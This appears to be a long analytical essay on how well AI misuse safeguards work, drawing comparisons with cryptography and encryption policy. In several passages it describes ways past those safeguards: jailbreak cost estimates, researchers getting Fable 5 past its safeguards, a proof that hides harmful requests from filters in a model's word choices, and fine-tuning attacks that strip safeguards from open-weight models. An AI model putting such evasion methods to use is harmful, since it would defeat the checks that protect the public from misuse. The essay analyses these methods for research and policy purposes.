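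*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and calculated the price of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak for hacking cost $24, and one that worked in every subject tested cost $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the price was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

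GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. The two sets of tests differ, but the contrast suggests that the classifiers around the model provided much of the protection. FAR.AI's prices assume an unskilled attacker who uses its toolkit, and it warns that experts would find many more ways past the safeguards. A price of $14,000 would deter a teenager with a grudge but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

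### Why most of the people a classifier flags are innocent

Suppose that 10 million people use a model one day and that 100 of them want help with a weapon. A classifier catches 95% of these 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. These numbers are only illustrative, although the error rates are close to the ones Anthropic has reported. The classifier flags

100 × 95% = 95 guilty users and 9,999,900 × 0.05% ≈ 5,000 innocent ones.

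Only 95 of the 5,095 flagged users, or 1.9%, are guilty, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.95% of innocent users. The table shows how this percentage depends on the error rate.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number of innocent users flagged | Number of guilty users flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
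| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Catching more of the guilty would hardly change this. If the classifier caught all 100, the guilty share of flagged users at an error rate of 0.05% would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The share is low because guilty users are so rare. If one user in 1,000 were guilty instead of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of the flagged users would be guilty.

Nobody outside the companies knows how rare harmful requests are, but Rescorla gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly using Claude's answers to train its own model, in more than 3 million exchanges. OpenAI was reportedly handling over 2 billion requests a day in 2025. Three million exchanges would be about 0.15% of one day's traffic at that volume, and someone planning an attack might need only a few dozen requests.

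A provider can accept 5,000 wrongful refusals a day, since most of those people can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but it could not reasonably close 5,000 innocent people's accounts or report them to the police. A second check that catches 95% of the remaining guilty users and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would leave about 90 guilty people and 50 innocent ones for a human to review.

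This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a toxicologist's questions might set off both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason the combination works well.

Setting the threshold again means choosing between two kinds of error. Anthropic's strict setting, which it calls a "safety margin", blocks many probably innocent requests to miss fewer harmful ones. As with the British police's threshold, complaints push the setting in only one direction, because customers notice when a model wrongly refuses a request but not when it helps a criminal.

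### Harm that the text does not show

A classifier with no such errors would still face requests that are harmless or harmful depending on who sends them. *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* (lemonhope, 2023) gives the example of a program that checks whether a firewall is set up correctly. The same program can check whether someone else's firewall is set up badly. Whether the request is harmful depends on who owns the firewall, which the user need not mention.

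In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, because a model that writes a persuasive email lacks information about what the email is for. A mail service, for instance, can check where the links in an email lead and whether thousands of strangers received the same message.

Harmless requests can also add up to a harmful whole. lemonhope points out that buying any one of duct tape, zip ties, prepaid phones or very large sacks is normal, but that a shopkeeper might worry about a customer who wanted all four. If the customer buys them on separate visits, the shopkeeper can intervene only by identifying the customer, keeping records and being willing to act on them. Similarly, a provider that wants to catch harmful combinations of requests must keep and search its customers' conversations, many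 of which are private.

More context does not always settle the matter either. lemonhope's father once went to buy beer with a family friend's son, and the cashier refused to sell it because it looked as if the beer was for the boy. The father then went to another cashier, who did not know about the refusal and sold it to him.

Professionals can disagree about a request even after reading all of it. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers were doing routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could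 identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion also had some outside support. Anthropic had given Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted innocent programming work more often.

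The episode shows how little providers usually know about their customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it had to suspend both models for everyone. Verifying customers before giving them access supplies some of the missing context. A company that defends banks against hackers, for example, has a plausible reason to look for vulnerabilities. Security Point Break's *Anthropic asked Washington to regulate AI then lost its models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that about 200 trusted organisations used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

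That is a substantial benefit, and the safeguards on a public model would probably have prevented much of it. But verification favours large, established organisations over independent researchers, who do a lot of security work. A provider also cannot tell from a customer's credentials whether an employee has turned dishonest or someone has stolen a password.

### A proof that some harmful requests look innocent

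*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), uses cryptography to show that filters have limits that better engineering cannot remove. A cipher is misuse-resistant if no realistic attacker can tell its output from random bits. Ball and colleagues use the same idea against the defender, so that the filter cannot tell a harmful prompt from an innocent one.

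Their main result concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. It makes these assumptions:

- The filter may not reject everything. It must accept nearly all the prompts from some source of innocent prompts, and that source must produce many different ones.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise the provider could use the filter in place of the model.
- The filter's makers can try out prompts on the model while building the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations.
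- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that a person can create quickly, together with the answer, but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing time.

The best-known time-lock puzzle asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after dividing *r*^(2^*t*) by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Anyone can find it by starting with *r* and squaring *t* times, keeping only the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers does not help. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

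For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Then *n* = 77, and squaring *r* ten times modulo *n* gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computes 2⁴ = 16, the same answer. A real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits, and *t* can be in the billions.

The proof then goes roughly like this:

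1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model normally makes random choices as it writes, for example between "big" and "large". The attacker runs the source of innocent prompts but lets the bits from the first step decide these choices. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
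3. The model works out which choices the attacker made, recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle. Without the answer, it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let the prompt through or reject innocent prompts about as often.

A fast filter that could reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart would break the time-lock puzzle. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle above, but cryptographers have since built others that should withstand one.

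Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check replies, even filters with more computing time than the model. The result applies only where the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

The theorem shows that filtering fails for at least one model, not for every model. The model in the proof is unusually able to recover and obey messages hidden in word choices, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that it is contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered theoretical.

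The proof also does not cover a filter that reads the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, or one with as much computing time as the model. Such filters may not work, but the proof does not rule them out. A provider that checks a customer's identity also uses information that the proof leaves out. A filter that misses a mathematician's hidden message may still stop most people who ask openly for what they want.

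### Is it worth making misuse harder?

Rescorla judged in July 2026 that it is "not practical" to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He described the safeguards on hosted models as modestly effective and saw no sign that defenders would soon gain a lasting advantage over attackers. Even if they did, well-funded attackers could still use open-weight models, which are only slightly less capable. He therefore recommended more effort to limit the damage, for example by controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons and fixing the software that hospitals and power stations depend on.

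The AI Security Institute agrees that safeguards cannot prevent all misuse, and notes that the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models still give defenders time, after a dangerous ability first appears, to repair software, pass laws and prepare before anyone can get it cheaply. The organisations that found 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview were using this kind of time. Rescorla doubts that it will be enough for software, because attackers have similar tools and may find many flaws before anyone fixes them.

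Both positions can be right, because they concern different people. Rescorla himself expects that strict rules on mainstream services could greatly reduce how much sexual imagery people make of others without consent. Many who make such images have little skill and would not go to much trouble. Partial protection is useful there, since each image prevented spares someone harm. With a biological weapon, a single success could be catastrophic. But an attacker who needs a model's help for every step is less likely to have the skill to defeat its safeguards, so even imperfect safeguards may stop some of the people it matters most to stop.

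A barrier does little if people can easily avoid it. Rescorla cites research that found no overall fall in activity after the closure of Mr. Deepfakes, a site for fake sexual images, because users moved to other sites. FAR.AI's prices suggest that the same could happen with hosted models. An attacker who would have to spend $14,000 on Claude can try Grok for $58, if Grok is capable enough for the purpose. How long one company's safeguards delay attackers therefore depends on its least careful competitor and on how soon a model with the same abilities is free to download.

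## Can a model with public weights be made hard to use for harm?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own computer without most of the provider's safeguards. Classifiers like Anthropic's are additions to the model, so the user can leave them off. The provider also has no accounts to monitor or close. Refusal training comes with the download because it changes the weights, but the user can change them again by fine-tuning. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can only improve the next release, because it cannot recall the copies people already have.

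Refusal training can be weak even before anyone alters the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete attacks on software without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

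### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of principles for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public, so that an enemy could steal the machine "without causing trouble". AES meets this standard. Anyone can read its specification, but an attacker without the key still has at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. If a key leaks, its owner picks a new one and keeps using the same cipher.

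An open-weight model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, because the developer publishes the weights and users need no secret to run or alter them. A hosted model's weights are secret, but they make a poor key. A provider can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it cannot do the same to stolen weights, which keep working without the provider's filters. A hosted model is therefore safe only as long as nobody steals its weights. Attackers have an open-weight model from the day it is released, so it can meet Kerckhoffs's standard only if nobody can do much harm with it, however they alter it.

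People often cite the principle to argue for openness in AI. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from the long campaign against "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it. They concede that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they oppose relying on secrecy because it gives designers false confidence and stops outsiders from finding flaws.

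Hall and colleagues draw three parallels between security and AI. Both fields deal with systems too complex to describe in full, so designers need simplified models that state both what a system protects against and what it doesn't. Both can use outside scrutiny to find problems the makers missed. Both also affect people who can neither understand the technology nor avoid it, such as a bank's customers or a defendant whose bail depends partly on an algorithm. The public therefore needs some other reason to trust it.

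These are good reasons to publish methods, test results and known weaknesses, but weaker reasons to publish weights. Hall and colleagues say their principles do not require disclosing every detail. Scrutiny makes software safer when somebody fixes the flaws it uncovers, and most users install the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. But someone who uses a model to break into hospital computers has no reason to install a fix that would stop them.

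*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to analyze obscurity and describes the case against it as one of "security economics and human behavior", not computer science. If that is right, the case applies to AI only where people have similar reasons to look for flaws and fix them. The paper also notes that AI companies now use security-by-obscurity arguments to justify keeping their models secret.

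### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

One way to make a model safe in anyone's hands is never to teach it the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, changing only the data. Their filter had two stages:

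1. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched the training data for these terms and approved any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining 8% and decided which of them to remove.

The word search takes very little computation, and even the classifier, which took most of the effort, used less than 1% as much as training the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, including some harmless biology text.

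The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The original test was easy to cheat, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

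O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents. The protection lasted for the full run of about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not much. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, and anyone equipped to run it could run it for longer.

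Data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The documents and test questions in this experiment cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain nothing truly dangerous. A real attacker would need experts to collect and check more dangerous material. The missing data are the closest thing an open-weight model has to a key, but an attacker with money and expertise can acquire them, and anyone can use them once one person has published them.

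A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and, with each one, gave the models a research summary containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine can therefore restore some of what the filter removed. The researchers reply that the model adds little, because a person could use the search engine without it. That is a fair point about a single fact, but less so about a long project in which the model has to find and combine hundreds.

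The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its model on filtered data, keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. Access to the database would work much like a key, because the provider could grant or withdraw it without changing the model.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Two other research teams removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, but can learn a tendency to be rude or obliging from almost any text. If so, filtering can do little to prevent phishing, since a fraudulent email requires only ordinary writing skills.

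The researchers also tried training their models on biology papers that another language model had rewritten to be wrong. This added little protection and often raised their scores on the dangerous subjects, perhaps because the models learned the vocabulary.

All these results come from models with 6.9 billion weights that were not trained as chatbots. A much larger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts from what remains.

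### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI applied the same idea to a model with about 3 trillion weights. The company had noticed that its models were getting better at hacking although nobody was training them for it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the general programming tasks.

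Moonshot measured the effect with its own test. The model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. The table shows the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Maier and Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
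| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model fails on 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the version without the cuts, but the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

The effect was probably small because attacking software takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing it, such as reading a large program, spotting an error and testing ideas. Moonshot also started late, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights already held whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the first day of training.

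*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights with greater hacking ability than any existing model. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Reducing the model's hacking ability also makes it less useful to those organisations, because it is less able to demonstrate an attack that would convince a sceptical manager that a flaw is real.

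### Is this like deleting a weak cipher?

Leaving knowledge out of a model resembles leaving weak ciphers out of TLS 1.3. The protection does not depend on the user's choices, because nobody can accidentally enable what has been left out.

TLS could drop its old ciphers with very little loss to honest users because newer ones do the same job better. Knowledge of how a virus spreads has no safer substitute, and a vaccine researcher needs it as much as an attacker does. A deleted cipher is also hard to bring back, because both computers in a TLS connection must support it. If someone adds an old cipher to their browser, a server running only TLS 1.3 still won't use it. But the owner of a downloaded model doesn't need anyone else's agreement to add the missing knowledge.

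Deletion is also less exact in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer who deletes a cipher's code from a library knows that the library can no longer run that cipher. But when Moonshot deleted the hacking lessons, most of the model's hacking ability remained.

### Training a model to resist alteration

The other main approach lets the model learn the dangerous material and then tries to make that knowledge hard to recover. Several research groups published methods of this kind in 2024. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed one called TAR. During training, it repeatedly simulates a user fine-tuning the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning is less effective. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous subjects push its activations in an unrelated direction, which scrambles its answers.

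O'Brien and colleagues report that, in later evaluations, other researchers could consistently undo these safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes within a few dozen. Two evaluations of TAR also found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

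The likely reason is that these methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour on top of a model's existing abilities, so a little more fine-tuning can bring the old behaviour back. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by mistake.

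Circuit breaking did succeed in one test where filtering failed. The table compares the two.

| What the user does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on sensitive biology | Lasts for about 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tunes on Wikipedia articles | Unaffected | Fails quickly |
| Supplies the answer with the question | Fails | Works |
| Fine-tunes and supplies the answer | Fails | Fails |

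A model with both safeguards did better across the individual attacks than a model with only one. A user who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information defeated each safeguard and the combination. These results date from August 2025, and someone may since have found a more durable method.

Outsiders found the weaknesses because researchers had published their methods, the kind of scrutiny Hall and colleagues recommend. Cryptographers also expect most new ciphers to fail when others attack them, but no safeguard for open-weight models has yet matched AES's record of withstanding attacks.

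### Testing the worst case before release

If safeguards may not last, a developer can ask how much harm a model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions. The first is whether someone could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, the level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

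*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered its own model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. The altered models did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. In most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release gpt-oss.

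OpenAI's test follows Kerckhoffs's advice by assuming that an attacker has the model and knows how to modify it. Including web browsing also matters, because it covers the case where someone supplies information the model lacks. OpenAI has better training tools than almost any criminal, so the test probably overstates what most attackers could have done at the time. But attackers can keep using the weights for years, with techniques that nobody had invented when OpenAI ran the test.

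OpenAI's second question is a weaker basis for a decision than its first. A release that adds little to what is already available does little harm by itself, but if every developer reasons this way, each can go slightly further than the last, and the total harm can become large. Moonshot's argument about Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same weakness, because the limit rises as the best closed models improve.

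Someone with enough computing power could train Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on security exercises again, so the 90.5% it reached without the cuts is a better guide to the worst case than the 81% it scored on release. A determined attacker might do better still by training it specifically for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### How much time can safeguards buy?

Safeguards on hosted models delay attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long that takes for general ability. It takes the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counts back to when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar comparisons for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight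 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026).

| Ability | Date | Open-weight models | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| General | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | Leading models | 6–10 months | AISI |
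| Hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

K3.1 Pro's gap grew by 29 days over a 29-day period because no better open-weight model appeared. The hacking gaps come from different tests and older models, so they do not show that open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general. Companies may also have had equally capable models for some time before releasing them, which would make the true gaps longer.

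The organisations that used Mythos Preview to find 10,000 software flaws had about five months' head start before Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. But flaws still have to be fixed and the updates installed, so a hospital that takes a year to update its computers gains little from that head start.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the next model to catch up. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks, although neither completed the hardest one AISI tried. Five months after Mythos 5's restricted release, anyone with enough computing power could download a model that had similar ability even after Moonshot's cuts.

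The result supports Moonshot's claim that it did not go beyond the best closed models. But its cuts probably delayed few attackers, because DeepSeek's model scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Filtering might delay attackers longer in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and harder to replace. Even there, the delay would last only until a developer released an equally capable unfiltered model.

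## Why do cryptographers refuse to make encryption hard for criminals to use?

Most AI companies accept that they should try to keep criminals from using their models, even if they disagree about how, but most cryptographers reject the same goal for encryption. In an app with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal or WhatsApp, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the app protects a drug dealer's messages just as well as a doctor's. Cryptographers have repeatedly opposed proposals to change this.

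The cryptographers who refuse are often the same people who want to prevent accidental misuse. Matthew Green, who with Matthew Smith urged library makers to treat programmers' failures as critical, also co-wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) with 14 others. The paper is a well-known case against giving the authorities access to encrypted data.

### The Clipper chip

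In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies kept a copy of each chip's key. Police with legal authorisation could obtain the key and listen. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip, and the receiving chip would not work if that block was invalid.

The check on the block was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 (2¹⁶) would pass. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, showed that a user could find a passing block by trial and error, typically in under an hour. The call would then have strong encryption and the police would have no working way in, so the safeguard would have worked only against people who didn't try to get around it.

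The US government gave up on such schemes by 2000, under pressure from industry and some US allies. The FBI had warned in 1992 that within three years it would be able to understand at most 40% of its wiretaps. Abelson and colleagues point out that this did not happen and that police surveillance instead became far more effective. The failed forecast is a reason to be wary of new ones, although end-to-end encryption was rare in the 1990s and is now standard in apps with billions of users.

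### Why a key for the police is a risk for everyone

*Keys under doormats* examines a more modern version of the idea:

1. The sender's app encrypts a message with a fresh random key.
2. The app encrypts that key so that only the recipient can recover it.
3. The app encrypts the same key a second time, for an "escrow agent" that the government trusts.
4. Police who have intercepted the message take it to the agent with a warrant, and the agent recovers the key.

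This would undo two of the improvements in TLS 1.3. Anyone who stole the agent's private key could decrypt every message ever encrypted for it. Anyone who obtained a message's key could also alter the message without the recipient noticing, because the same key protects against tampering.

The agent's key would be extremely valuable to a thief. Engineers normally keep such a key offline or split it among several people, but this is hard to do when police want access quickly and often. Abelson and colleagues give two examples of security failures. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through a feature of Vodafone Greece's equipment meant for lawful wiretaps. When the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches with similar features, it found security problems in all of them. These cases show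 that the danger is real, but not how often a carefully built system would fail.

Criminals can also switch to another tool. Strong encryption libraries are free, and a government cannot delete the copies people already have. An FBI key in every phone sold in the United States would not cover phones that travellers bring with them, which may be the ones that matter most in a terrorism case. But many criminals are careless or want to use the same apps as everyone else. In a 2018 essay, officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services if they learned that investigators could gain access.

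Abelson and colleagues also ask who would hold the keys. If Britain can demand access to an app's messages, China can make the same demand of a British app that Chinese citizens use. A design that relies on the key holder being honest is dangerous when the key holder is hostile, and the app's maker cannot choose which governments will demand access.

### Scanning before encryption

Some governments now favour client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption alone and checks messages on the user's own device. To find known images of child abuse, it would work roughly like this:

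1. A child-protection organisation that may legally hold such images computes a short fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint changes little if someone resizes the image.
2. The user's phone computes a fingerprint for each picture before encrypting it.
3. If a fingerprint is on the list, the phone reports the picture.

New images and messages from adults grooming children are not on any list, so a machine learning model has to judge them.

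*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), which shares eleven authors with *Keys under doormats*, calls client-side scanning "bulk intercept". The scanning software searches a device for evidence against its owner, whereas an antivirus program searches it to protect them. Users can't check what the software's list of fingerprints covers, and a government could search for political material just by adding that material's fingerprints. Hackers or an abusive partner might also take over the software. Knowledgeable criminals could alter their images to avoid a match.

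In August 2021, Apple announced a cautious plan to scan photos on users' devices. It would have checked only for known illegal images, and users could have avoided it by not backing up their photos to iCloud. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that Apple used some of the best people in the field, but still judge the result insecure. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

The warning about political material is a prediction, but duties to remove material from servers have already grown. France and Germany long required companies to take down Nazi material, and the EU later extended the duty to terrorist material in general. Many people would approve of that extension, so growth in scope is not always abuse, but it does show that the list of banned material is likely to grow.

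### The governments' case

With a judge's permission, police can search a home or open a parcel. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that "the online world is no different." End-to-end encryption completely prevents one kind of search, however serious the crime or strong the evidence. The spokesperson argued that such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

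The people harmed when criminals use encryption often never chose to use it themselves. A child in an abuse video gains nothing from the encryption that hides the video, and suffers again as it circulates. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a coalition of child rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for companies to search for all forms of online child abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, which collects reports of abuse images, says that matching known images works and preserves privacy.

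James Comey, then head of the FBI, said it was better to plan for lawful access while designing a product than to improvise after the police arrive with a warrant. His argument resembles the one for misuse-resistant libraries.

Companies also accept some of the risk that cryptographers warn about. By default, Apple keeps the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos in its own data centres, and most customers never change this setting. This lets Apple help people who have locked themselves out, but it also exposes their data to anyone who can steal the keys and to authorities who can demand them.

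The dispute is largely about whether anyone can build a way to access encrypted communications that only the intended people can use. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues complained that no government had described one precisely enough to test. The GCHQ officials' 2018 essay was more specific, suggesting that a messaging company could secretly add a police officer to a conversation. The encryption would stay intact, but the app would have to mislead its users about who was listening, and an intruder who gained control of the feature could listen too.

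### Britain's order to Apple

Apple also offers Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices. In January 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the company's ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the option from Britain the following month. After US politicians objected, Britain reportedly replaced the notice. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new notice covers only British users and that Apple has challenged it too.

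On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting the notice existed would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and should hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the law may not give the government power to regulate what security a company offers its customers.

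The contents of the notice are still secret, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new British users cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection and that existing users will have to turn it off by a date Apple hasn't announced yet. Honest users in Britain are therefore losing an option that people elsewhere still have. Criminals can encrypt their files with other software before uploading them, although many probably won't bother.

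### The EU's proposals on scanning messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child abuse that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. Critics call it "Chat Control". In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the general obligation to scan private messages. A temporary law adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted ones.

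The institutions are still negotiating permanent rules. The table shows their positions on voluntary scanning in November 2026, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* describes them.

| | At least nine member states | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | Any user's | Specific users' |
| What to look for | Known images, new images and grooming | Known images |
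| Approval | The company decides | Needed in advance, reportedly from a judge |

By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. That agreement is now in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that removing it could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices.

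The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers that far from certain. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), the campaigner Patrick Breyer reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Cryptographers' opposition is clearly still strong, although an open letter cannot show how many experts disagree with it.

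### Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

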